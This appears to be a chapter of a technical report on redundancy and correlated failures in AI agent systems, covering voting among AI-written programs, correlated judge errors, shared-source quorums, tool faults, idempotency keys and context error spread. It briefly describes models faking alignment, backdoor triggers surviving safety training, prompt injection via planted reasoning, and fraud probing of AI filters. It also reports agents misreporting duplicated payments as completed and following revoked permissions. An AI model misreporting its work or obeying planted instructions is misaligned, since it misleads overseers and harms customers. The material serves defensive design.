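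In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 AI models, run through five agent systems, and asked each model for one program in each of three programming languages, 69 in all. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

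Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

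Voting still helped. The researchers tried every possible group of three.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share with no failures | 56% (27 programs) | 68% |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting reduced the mean from 387 to 131 mostly by protecting against picking one very bad program, which was responsible for over half of all the failures. More than half of the programs had no failures to remove. Without the bad program, the mean for single programs would be about 173, and the published counts imply a mean of about 123 for groups of three. Voting could not help when two of the three programs had made the mistake about circles, because the wrong answer then had a majority.

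In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of problems. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor hopeless. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was only 24 per cent when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

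No combination in this study did better than the best single model, so a developer might gain more from choosing a better model than from adding votes. The researchers did not test the largest models, however. They also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because of the same faulty reasoning. Testing whether programs fail on the same inputs can therefore miss some of the causes they share.

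### AI models that make the same mistakes

Agent designers often use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether different models make mistakes on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

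Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Tempting wrong answers are still a problem for safeguards, because a case that misleads one model is likely to mislead its checker.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges, which pick the better of two responses. They used five models with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

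n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the result is about 3.5. This measures how much independent information the ten votes contain, but it does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

A second experiment included three much stronger judges, which were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong labels in the test data might explain part of this, since a few wrong labels would make up a larger share of an accurate judge's apparent errors than of a less accurate judge's.

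The weaker models made different mistakes from the stronger ones. Combining five of them with six strong models raised the equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strong judges was 93.3 per cent accurate, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed group of 11. Adding judges whose errors are less correlated helps only if they are also good enough at the task.

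### Votes that rest on the same evidence

Even models with quite different weaknesses will agree on a wrong answer if they all read the same wrong record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses agents that vote on whether to allow a risky action, such as deleting a copy of a database. It works out the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough voters to get the action approved.

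Suppose the shop requires three of five AI reviewers to approve a large refund. If three of them read the same order record, a single outdated record can lead to a wrong approval. If two reviewers use different lookup services, it may seem that two faults are needed, but one can still be enough if both services read the same database. The designer therefore has to trace each source back to its origin.

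Adding more reviewers under the same three-vote rule cannot raise the number of faults needed to approve the refund, because any three reviewers who could approve it before still can. To raise that number, the shop must give the reviewers separate sources or require more votes. How much this helps depends on how many reviewers one fault can affect. If approval takes m votes and no single fault affects more than r voters, at least m/r faults are needed, rounded up.

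He and Yu also simulated votes in which two of three reviewers had to approve an action. When all three reviewers shared a corrupted source, they approved 97 per cent of unsafe actions. Three different models with the same source did no better. Giving each reviewer a separate source reduced the figure to 7 per cent, even when all three used the same model. These results illustrate the argument but are weak evidence about real models, because the researchers programmed the simulated reviewers to respond to faults in this way. They prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but reported no results.

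*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) provides some evidence from real agents. In its experiment, several agents read one shared feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. A judge that reviewed their conclusions did not bring the rate below half either, even though it could see the original material.

Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's opinions. In *POIROT* (2026), groups of agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. When they voted alone, they were unanimous in 0 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. When they read each other's self-assessments before voting, this rose to between 30 and 79 per cent. In one test, the individual votes became more accurate but the group's decision did not, because more of the agents made the same mistakes. Collecting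 each vote before the agents share anything avoids this problem and takes little extra effort.

### Do AI alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. No technique is fully reliable, so some AI companies plan to combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these techniques would fail together. If they did, combining them would be little safer than using one.

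The paper compares seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques train a model using feedback, which comes from people, from another AI model or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself. The paper judges all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
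- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. This doesn't depend on a judge, but an already deceptive model might defeat it. In the paper's table, the two techniques clearly share only the last weakness in the list, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

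The argument that shared weaknesses matter is sound, but the table is weaker evidence that these techniques would fail together. Its entries are the authors' judgements, and some conflict with the text. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The authors chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which developers would add as further layers.

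Two techniques that share a weakness also don't necessarily fail together every time that weakness is exposed. Suppose two techniques can fail only when a dangerous condition is present, which is 10 per cent of the time, and each then fails half the time, independently of the other. Each fails in 5 per cent of all cases, so a designer who assumed the failures were independent across all cases would expect both to fail in 0.25 per cent. Both actually fail in 2.5 per cent, ten times as often. Adding the second technique still halves the risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

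Experiments give mixed evidence on whether safeguards fail together. Work by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, which Dung and Mai cite, found a real case of joint failure, in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model. But when Hossain and colleagues applied one common training method to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Sharing a training method therefore did not by itself make these models fail together, although the experiment measured mistakes in judging answers, not dangerous behaviour.

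Several methods of overseeing AI models also depend on the models writing out their reasoning where people or software can read it, so these methods would all weaken if the models stopped.

### Attackers choose the coincidence

Multiplying failure rates works for accidents such as a stale record, which is no more likely to occur when the duplicate check is broken. It doesn't work for theft, because a thief might wait for the check to fail. An employee who learned that the check was off could submit a second refund that afternoon, however unlikely the two faults were to coincide by chance.

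Attackers can also search for an input that every safeguard misses. Suppose a shop's AI filter misses one fraudulent refund request in 100, and an independent reviewer also misses one in 100. A fraudulent request then gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. A fraudster who uses software to write 10,000 different requests can expect about one to succeed, and can reuse it until the shop notices. If the fraudster can test each safeguard separately, and can adjust a request to get past one without changing how the other responds, it takes about 100 attempts to defeat each, or 200 in total.

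For attacks, the designer needs to ask what an attacker would have to control and how hard that would be. Three data sources that share one administrator password count as one. Ghanem (2026) similarly argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that when AI models write, protect and test software, anything they share gives an attacker a way into all of them. Counting separate faults, as in the voting example, is useful here because it does not rely on probabilities. However, an attacker might forge the records of where data came from to make one source look like three.

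Many defences against accidents also work against attacks. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of AI agents that control electricity grids, considers both false data from an attacker and ordinary errors in the grid's records. The two can look identical to the software, so a check has to handle both. Comparing the data with a second source that the attacker cannot alter would reveal either problem.

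Limits on repeated attempts are aimed more specifically at attackers. If the shop freezes an account after three rejected refund requests, the fraudster needs thousands of accounts to make 10,000 attempts. The rejected requests can also alert staff long before an attempt succeeds.

### Sagan: when redundancy makes a system less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can increase the danger. He was writing about proposals after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to post more guards at nuclear sites, and he gave three reasons.

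A part added for safety can cause an accident. Engineers had added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure. In 1966, it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding guards can also add risk, because any guard might help a thief. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being someone who would, a site with ten guards has about a one in 100 chance of employing at least one.

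People may also do less because they expect others to do the work. Finally, they may use the extra protection to take more risk. Suppose the shop adds a second duplicate check that prevents 80 per cent of wrongful refunds and then lets the agent pay refunds ten times as large. If losses grow in proportion, the shop will lose twice as much as before.

Supporters of redundancy can point to the programming experiments, where voting reduced failures even though the programs were far from independent. A spare can therefore help even when it shares a cause of failure with the original. The experiments don't answer Sagan's other points, because people may take less care when they know others are checking, and programs don't. The political scientist Martin Landau had already argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make a government more reliable than any of its parts, just as spare components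 do for a machine. That holds only if the agencies don't all rely on each other to catch mistakes.

Sagan's examples support checking how a new safeguard could cause harm and how people will behave once they have it, though he did not oppose redundancy in general. The shop could keep the old refund limit for several months after adding the second check, and raise it only if the records show fewer wrongful payments. It could also make one named person responsible for each check, so that nobody assumes a colleague is doing it.

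### What makes safeguards different

Giving two safeguards different names, programming languages or suppliers is easy, but the experiments suggest that this often changes little. Two companies can also be entirely separate and still build their products on the same AI model, as Ghanem points out. Four differences are more likely to matter:

- **Information.** One safeguard reads the shop's records and the other reads the payment provider's.
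- **Method.** One is an AI model that judges a request, and the other is a fixed rule that blocks any refund above the order's price.
- **Control.** No single password, update or administrator can change both.
- **Response.** One blocks the action, and the other limits or reverses the damage if the action goes ahead.

A fixed rule cannot determine whether a customer's kettle was broken. But its mistakes are largely unrelated to the model's, so a persuasive message that misleads the model has no effect on the rule. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence between safeguards in this way, though only for the kinds of fault they cover.

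A designer can also measure how far a checker shares another model's blind spots. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses that model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30 per cent of the refund agent's wrong requests, but only 10 per cent of wrong requests staff wrote as a test. The ratio is 3, so the reviewer is much worse at catching the agent's mistakes than the staff test alone would suggest. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The two sets of mistakes should be similarly hard to spot, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

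None of these differences protects against a wrong requirement. Ashmore and colleagues note that programs written by separate teams can all meet the same mistaken specification perfectly. If the shop's refund policy mistakenly requires delivery charges to be refunded twice, the agent, the reviewer and the fixed rule can all follow it correctly, and the shop will lose money until someone questions the policy.

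## Making tool calls safe when tools fail

The shop's refund agent learns about orders and the results of its own actions only through its tools' replies. When a tool fails, the agent may get an error message, no reply, or a reply that looks normal but is wrong.

Some faults announce themselves, so the agent or the surrounding software can tell that something has gone wrong. Others are silent.

| Fault | Kind | Example at the shop |
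|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Announced | The payment service sends no answer within ten seconds |
| Refusal | Announced | The service rejects the agent's password, or replies that it has had too many requests |
| Malformed reply | Announced | An order record arrives with text where the price should be |
| Stale data | Silent | The agent receives yesterday's copy of an order |
| Partial data | Silent | A search returns 50 of a customer's 80 payments, with no sign that there are more |
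| Plausible but wrong data | Silent | A lookup returns another customer's balance |

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, gives an example of the last kind. A tool returns a believable amount but attaches it to the wrong store, although the source table is correct. Partial data can do as much harm, because an agent may mistake it for the whole record, as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) warns.

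Even when an agent is alerted to a fault, it may not know the most important fact. If a payment request times out, for example, the agent knows that no reply came but not whether the payment went through.

### How agents cope with each kind

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios and changed one tool reply in each. Forty scenarios had execution errors, such as timeouts and refused permissions. Another 40 had stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, and the other 40 tested attacks.

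| Model | Execution errors passed, out of 40 | Bad data passed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (two set-ups) | 40 and 40 | 19 and 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

Overall, the agents passed 92 per cent of the scenarios with execution errors but fewer than half of those with bad data. The pass criteria explain part of the gap. After a timeout, an agent passed if it admitted that it had no answer, but with stale data it had to notice the problem itself. In one scenario, a tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion for India's current population. The tool's reply included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

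Automatic retries raised Llama's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but did not help with stale data. They also fixed every case of refused permission, but only because the test refused just one call, so the second attempt succeeded. A real refusal usually lasts until somebody changes the permission.

Most of these models were old by July 2026, and each scenario contained only one fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on longer tasks. The models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen families and were also well behind the leading ones. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs with no injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably not real. Instructing the agents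 to check every tool result made no difference.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave corrupted search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted them about half the time. They did so on 33 to 40 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all detected that a tool they needed was missing, but none of the eleven models tested flagged impossible location data.

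A wrong value can also spread to other tools. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents used the wrong value in a later tool call after 42.2 per cent of silent failures. They never did this with an explicit error message.

Announced faults also differ from one another. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. With faults in 15 to 20 per cent of tool calls, agents completed 98.75 per cent of tasks when the faults were timeouts and 93.75 per cent when they were rate-limit errors. Each fault had 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. One that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52, so the extra reasoning did not help.

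### Do larger models cope better?

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on problems reported in 1,774 open-source repositories of agent tools. About 71 per cent of the test faults were explicit errors, 10 per cent were delays or missing replies, 4 per cent were malformed replies, and 15 per cent were silent faults, in which the data was wrong but well-formed. The true share of silent faults is probably higher, since people report only what they notice.

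The researchers injected this mix into tasks for two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The average task-completion score fell by 60 per cent, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one.

The 60 per cent fall partly reflects the design of the test. More than nine in ten of the faults were permanent, so no model could get data from the affected tools. One agent said its map tool was unavailable and offered to try something else, and it scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 out of ten for fulfilling the task.

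The evidence on model size is also limited. The two models scored almost the same when there were no faults, so the tasks were poorly suited to revealing an advantage for the larger one. The results were also too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit.

More capable models handle some faults much better. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When an action succeeded but the reply was missing, six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs. Two weaker models did so in 18 per cent. All had instructions to perform every action exactly once. On faults that an immediate check could have resolved, removing that instruction raised the rate of duplicates from 29 to 51 per cent for the weaker models and from 4 to 7 per cent for the strong ones.

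### A lost reply and a stale balance

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent to charge £60 to a saved card for a new kettle. The agent can see the customer's account page, which is a copy that updates once a minute.

| Time | Event | Total taken | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59:57 | The agent requests a payment of £60 | £0 | Nothing yet |
| 9:59:58 | The service takes £60, but its reply gets lost | £60 | Nothing yet |
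| 10:00:00 | The account page updates | £60 | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:07 | The ten-second time limit runs out | £60 | A timeout error |
| 10:00:08 | The agent tries again, and the service takes another £60 | £120 | "Payment successful" |
| 10:00:15 | The agent reads the account page | £120 | One payment of £60, nothing owing |

The customer has paid £120, but the agent reports a single payment of £60. Neither fault alone would have caused this. If the first reply had arrived, the agent would have had no reason to retry. If the page had been up to date, the agent would have seen both payments and could have refunded one.

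The page misleads the agent here because it happened to update in the ten seconds between the two payments. This would happen after about 10 in every 60 lost replies. After another 7, the page would update in time to show both payments. After the remaining 43, it would show neither payment, and the agent might charge the card a third time.

The agent's final report would not help staff find the mistake. In Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as completed 90 per cent of the time.

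### Stopping the second payment

The time limit acts first and keeps the agent from waiting forever for a lost reply. But a shorter limit leaves more payments with an unknown outcome. If the payment service answers 99 per cent of requests within five seconds and 99.9 per cent within ten, cutting the limit from ten seconds to five raises unknown outcomes from one in 1,000 requests to ten.

The next safeguard is a limit on retries. If the software allows three, the worst result in the example is four payments, or £240. Retrying a lookup is usually harmless, but retrying a payment can send the money twice. When Li had the software repeat failed requests automatically, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The strong models would usually have checked before retrying, but the software repeated the action before the error reached them.

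Retries also make sense only for temporary faults. In the reasoning Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model treated every failure as possibly temporary. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

An idempotency key is a unique reference that makes a repeated request count only once. The software attaches the key to the first payment request and sends it again with every retry. The payment service recognises the key and returns the result of the first payment instead of taking another £60. In the example, the agent would have received its missing confirmation at 10:00:08, and the customer would have paid once.

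Keys also help with two faults that even the strong models handled badly. Those models caused a duplicate in 56 per cent of runs when a slow request went through after the agent had given up on it, and in 74 per cent when the network delivered one request twice. Li then let every tool that needed a key accept one, and agents attached keys in 98 per cent of runs with faults. In a group of four models, this cut duplicates from 61 to 9 per cent for slow requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for double deliveries.

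The remaining duplicates came from careless use of keys. Of the retries of slow requests, 432 reused the original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68 per cent of those led to duplicates. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

The software should therefore create the key, because this is safer than leaving it to the model. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the software calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the period in which it happens. If each period lasted a day, a retry just after midnight would get a new key and could take a second payment. A customer who ordered the same kettle twice in one day might be charged only once, because both orders would have the same key. The software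 avoids both problems if it creates one key for each intended payment and stores it before the first attempt.

### What keys leave unknown

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted or repeated simulated agent actions, for example by crashing the software just after an action took effect. With a full set of safeguards, including keys and a stored record of each action, the software repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler designs repeated 117.

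Xu then switched off only reconciliation, the step in which the restarted software checks the other system to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place, whereas with reconciliation on it always could. Without this step, a customer at the shop might pay once and never be sent the kettle, because the order still looks unpaid.

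Sending the request again with the same key can also show whether the first one took effect, if the service returns the original result. Resending doesn't help if the service has since deleted its record of the key. Xu's software reported unfinished actions as uncertain rather than resending them.

The full set of safeguards ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest design. It also did not mark an action as finished until evidence of the action had been saved, so faults in saving left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These figures come from recorded model responses to only 24 constructed cases. They are better evidence of what each safeguard does than of how often real agents would need it.

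Reading back the result means checking the other system's records before repeating an action or reporting it as done. Li studied cases where a reply was lost and the agent checked the records before trying again. The agent duplicated the action in 0.8 per cent of these cases when the records were up to date and in 13.4 per cent when they lagged. The shop's agent should therefore check the payment provider's own records, not the account page.

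Even perfect records can't show a payment that is still on its way, so an agent that sees no payment can't tell from them whether the request failed or is only slow. It risks paying twice if it tries again and leaving the order unpaid if it doesn't.

Waiting before checking helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 per cent of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84 per cent right.

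A misleading check can be worse than none. Among the strong models, duplicates were less common when agents could not check an action (13 per cent) than when they could (about 30 per cent). Agents that could not check usually asked a person. In another test, the software told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify any retry. The model then asked for help less often, and its duplicates after slow requests rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the promised check could not detect those requests either.

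The last defence is compensation, an action that makes up for an earlier one, such as refunding the second £60. It is an incomplete remedy, because the customer is £60 short until the refund arrives, and a duplicate email can't be unsent. The reply to a refund request can also get lost, so the refund needs its own key. Somebody also has to discover the double payment first, and agents seldom report their duplicates, so the shop still needs its nightly comparison of accounts.

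### When the model makes the wrong request

None of this helps if the model generates a request for the wrong payment. An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges, but it doesn't check whether the agent is charging the right customer. Other safeguards limit what a mistaken request can do, but each has a weakness.

| Safeguard | At the shop | Second failure that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can send refunds only to the original card, up to the order's price | Someone widens the permissions for an urgent job and forgets to narrow them again |
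| Separate credentials for test and live systems | An agent that tests new software has a password that the live database rejects | The agent finds a live password, as at PocketOS, or someone connects the test system to the live database |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted accounts stay recoverable for 30 days | Nobody notices the mistake in time, or the agent can also cancel the delay |
| Spending limits | The payment service stops refunds above a daily total | The running total is out of date |
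| Automatic cut-off | The software blocks payments after three errors in a row | The wrong payments cause no errors |

Permissions work only if the software refuses a request when it can't confirm that the agent is allowed to make it. Xu sent 100 actions with invalid or outdated authority to software that let such requests proceed and to software that refused them. The first carried out all 100, while the second carried out none and ran just as fast. However, this check would still allow a refund that the agent has permission to make but shouldn't.

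The length of a deletion delay should depend on how soon anyone would miss the data. Suppose the shop relies on customers to report missing accounts, and each customer visits at random about once every 90 days. About 28 per cent would visit within 30 days, and about 2 per cent within 48 hours. Notifying the account's owner when the delay begins would help much more than adding a few days.

A service that enforces a spending limit has to update the total as part of each payment. If it did so only once an hour, an agent stuck in a loop that paid a £40 refund every ten seconds could spend £14,400 before the limit took effect. A daily limit must also leave room for normal business. A shop that refunds £24,000 on an ordinary day needs a limit above that, so a faulty agent could waste thousands of pounds on a quiet morning. A second limit that caps total refunds on each order at the order's price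 is much tighter.

Automatic cut-offs usually count errors, so they miss silent faults. The shop could add one that triggers when successful refunds reach twice their usual hourly rate. Cut-offs should also count across all runs, because 200 runs that each make three attempts before stopping will send 600 requests to a service that is already struggling. A cut-off should block new payments but not lookups, because staff and agents still need to find out whether the last payment went through.

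### Software that repairs its own runs

The surrounding software can also try to match the remedy to the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a design that waits and retries after a timeout, corrects a rejected request, and fetches new data when the old data is stale. A verifier then checks the result. When the fixed budget for repairs runs out, the software stops, returns a partial answer or asks for help.

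They compared this design with simpler ones on 100 simulated tasks, using faults that the software could detect.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 2.24 |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8% | 3.63 |
| Self-repair | 98.8% | 3.25 |

Self-repair had a task completion rate 4.3 percentage points higher than retrying alone but needed about 45 per cent more calls. It helped most when few attempts were allowed. With one recovery attempt, self-repair completed 94.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 85.3 per cent for retrying. With five attempts, self-repair completed 100 per cent and retrying 99.2 per cent.

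Most of the extra calls came from the verifier, which did not raise the success rate on these detectable faults. In a separate comparison, removing it left the success rate at 99.3 per cent and cut the average number of calls from 3.30 to 2.30.

The verifier did matter for silent faults, where tools returned plausible but wrong data. Without it, self-repair gave undetected wrong answers in 17.6 per cent of tasks, and the simpler methods did so in 13 to 16 per cent. With the verifier, the figure was zero. However, the verifier had each task's success criteria, so it could recognise wrong answers that a real shop's software often can't. To check a customer's balance, the shop would need a second source, such as the payment provider, and the verifier could be no more accurate than that source.

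The main results came from simulations without a live AI model. In a small test with one, the agent completed 29 of 30 tasks without the verifier and all 30 with it, a difference too small to mean much. The simulated tools only searched, looked things up and calculated, so repeating a call could not charge anyone. Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks for purchases and other actions that are hard to undo. If the software had retried the kettle payment after its timeout without reusing the original key, the retry would have charged the customer a second time.

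## Keeping errors in context from spreading

A wrong value usually stays in an agent's context for the rest of the run. Suppose the shop's agent misreads order 4417 as 4471 and writes the wrong number in its notes. It then looks up a £90 toaster instead of a £40 kettle, requests a £90 refund, emails the customer about a toaster and updates the wrong account. All four mistakes come from the misread number. Comparing the email with the notes before sending it won't catch the error, because the email is based on those notes.

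The context can therefore be a shared cause of failure for every step that reads it. A later step is a useful check on an earlier one only if it gets its facts from outside the context.

### Five kinds of faulty context

| Kind | Example at the shop | Why it is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The notes omit that the customer has already received a replacement kettle | Nothing in the context points to the gap |
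| Stale | A note allows refunds without a photo, but the manager withdrew that permission last week | The note was once correct |
| Contradictory | One record gives the delivery date as 3 May and another as 3 June | The agent may use one date without mentioning the other |
| Truncated | The software cuts off the refund policy before its list of exceptions | The remaining text reads as if it were complete |
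| Planted | A customer's message includes an instruction to approve the refund | It arrives as ordinary text, like everything else the model reads |

Nobody seems to have counted how often each kind occurs. Shah and colleagues found 67 context and memory faults on GitHub, but grouped them differently. Fifty-nine involved misinterpreting inputs, such as when a parser could not extract a table from a model's output. The other eight involved storing or retrieving information. In one, the agent software LaVague could not save its screenshots because it created file names too long for the operating system. Truncated prompts belong to a separate category, which covers 48 faults of several types in the connection to the AI model. The taxonomy has no category for planted text.

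*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memories still contained revoked permissions. The agents took the unsafe action in 81.0 per cent of trials where their instructions had no rule against it, and in 12.9 per cent where a rule prohibited it. Most of the violations came from one scenario, the deletion of backups, where the rule allowed an exception and the revoked permission was worded as taking precedence. In the other four scenarios with a rule, the rate was 4.6 per cent. The scenarios with and without rules were different, so the gap between the 81.0 and 12.9 per cent rates does not measure how much a rule helps.

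### Errors that lead to more errors

An error in the context can also make new errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. Each model had a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

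The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers in the models' context. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the context reduced accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

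Models trained to reason before answering did much better. Versions of Qwen3 with this training were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This is encouraging because leading models now generally work this way. However, the test counted an update as correct even if it started from a wrong total, so an agent that correctly subtracted £40 from a wrong balance would pass even though the new balance was also wrong.

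Newer models may also give too much weight to their own earlier reasoning. In 2026, researchers planted instructions in the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and fed that reasoning to other models. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that the models were much more likely to follow instructions placed there. The companies have since blocked this attack.

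### What "17 times" measures

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.

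The 17-fold figure for separate agents measures the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents generated. Separate agents did not fail 17 times as many tasks, and the figure by itself did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

A second measure in the paper, the ratio of failed tasks, is about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks, separate agents on 37.0 per cent and coordinated teams on 46.3 per cent. By these averages, separate agents failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and coordinated teams failed about as often as single agents. Failures could not have risen 17-fold, because single agents already failed more than half of their tasks.

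If agents make mistakes independently and any one mistake spoils the result, n agents fail at most n times as often as one. For example, four agents that each make a mistake 5 per cent of the time will spoil the result 18.5 per cent of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent would. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves this limit and cites the 17.2 figure beside it, but the two measure different things.

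A coordinator helped agents keep track of what they knew. The rate of errors from overlooking established information was 8.3 per cent with a coordinator and 24.1 per cent among separate agents. But coordinated teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Coordinated teams succeeded 81 per cent more often than single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but about half as often on a planning game where each step depended on the one before. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the leading ones.

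### Damaged messages between agents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately damaged or removed messages between agents. They applied 15,882 faults across 100 tasks, including website administration and software repair, and 80.2 per cent of the affected runs failed. For 8,335 of these failures, the researchers had complete records of whether anything signalled a problem when the fault occurred, and in 20.7 per cent of those cases nothing did.

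| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The message has a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

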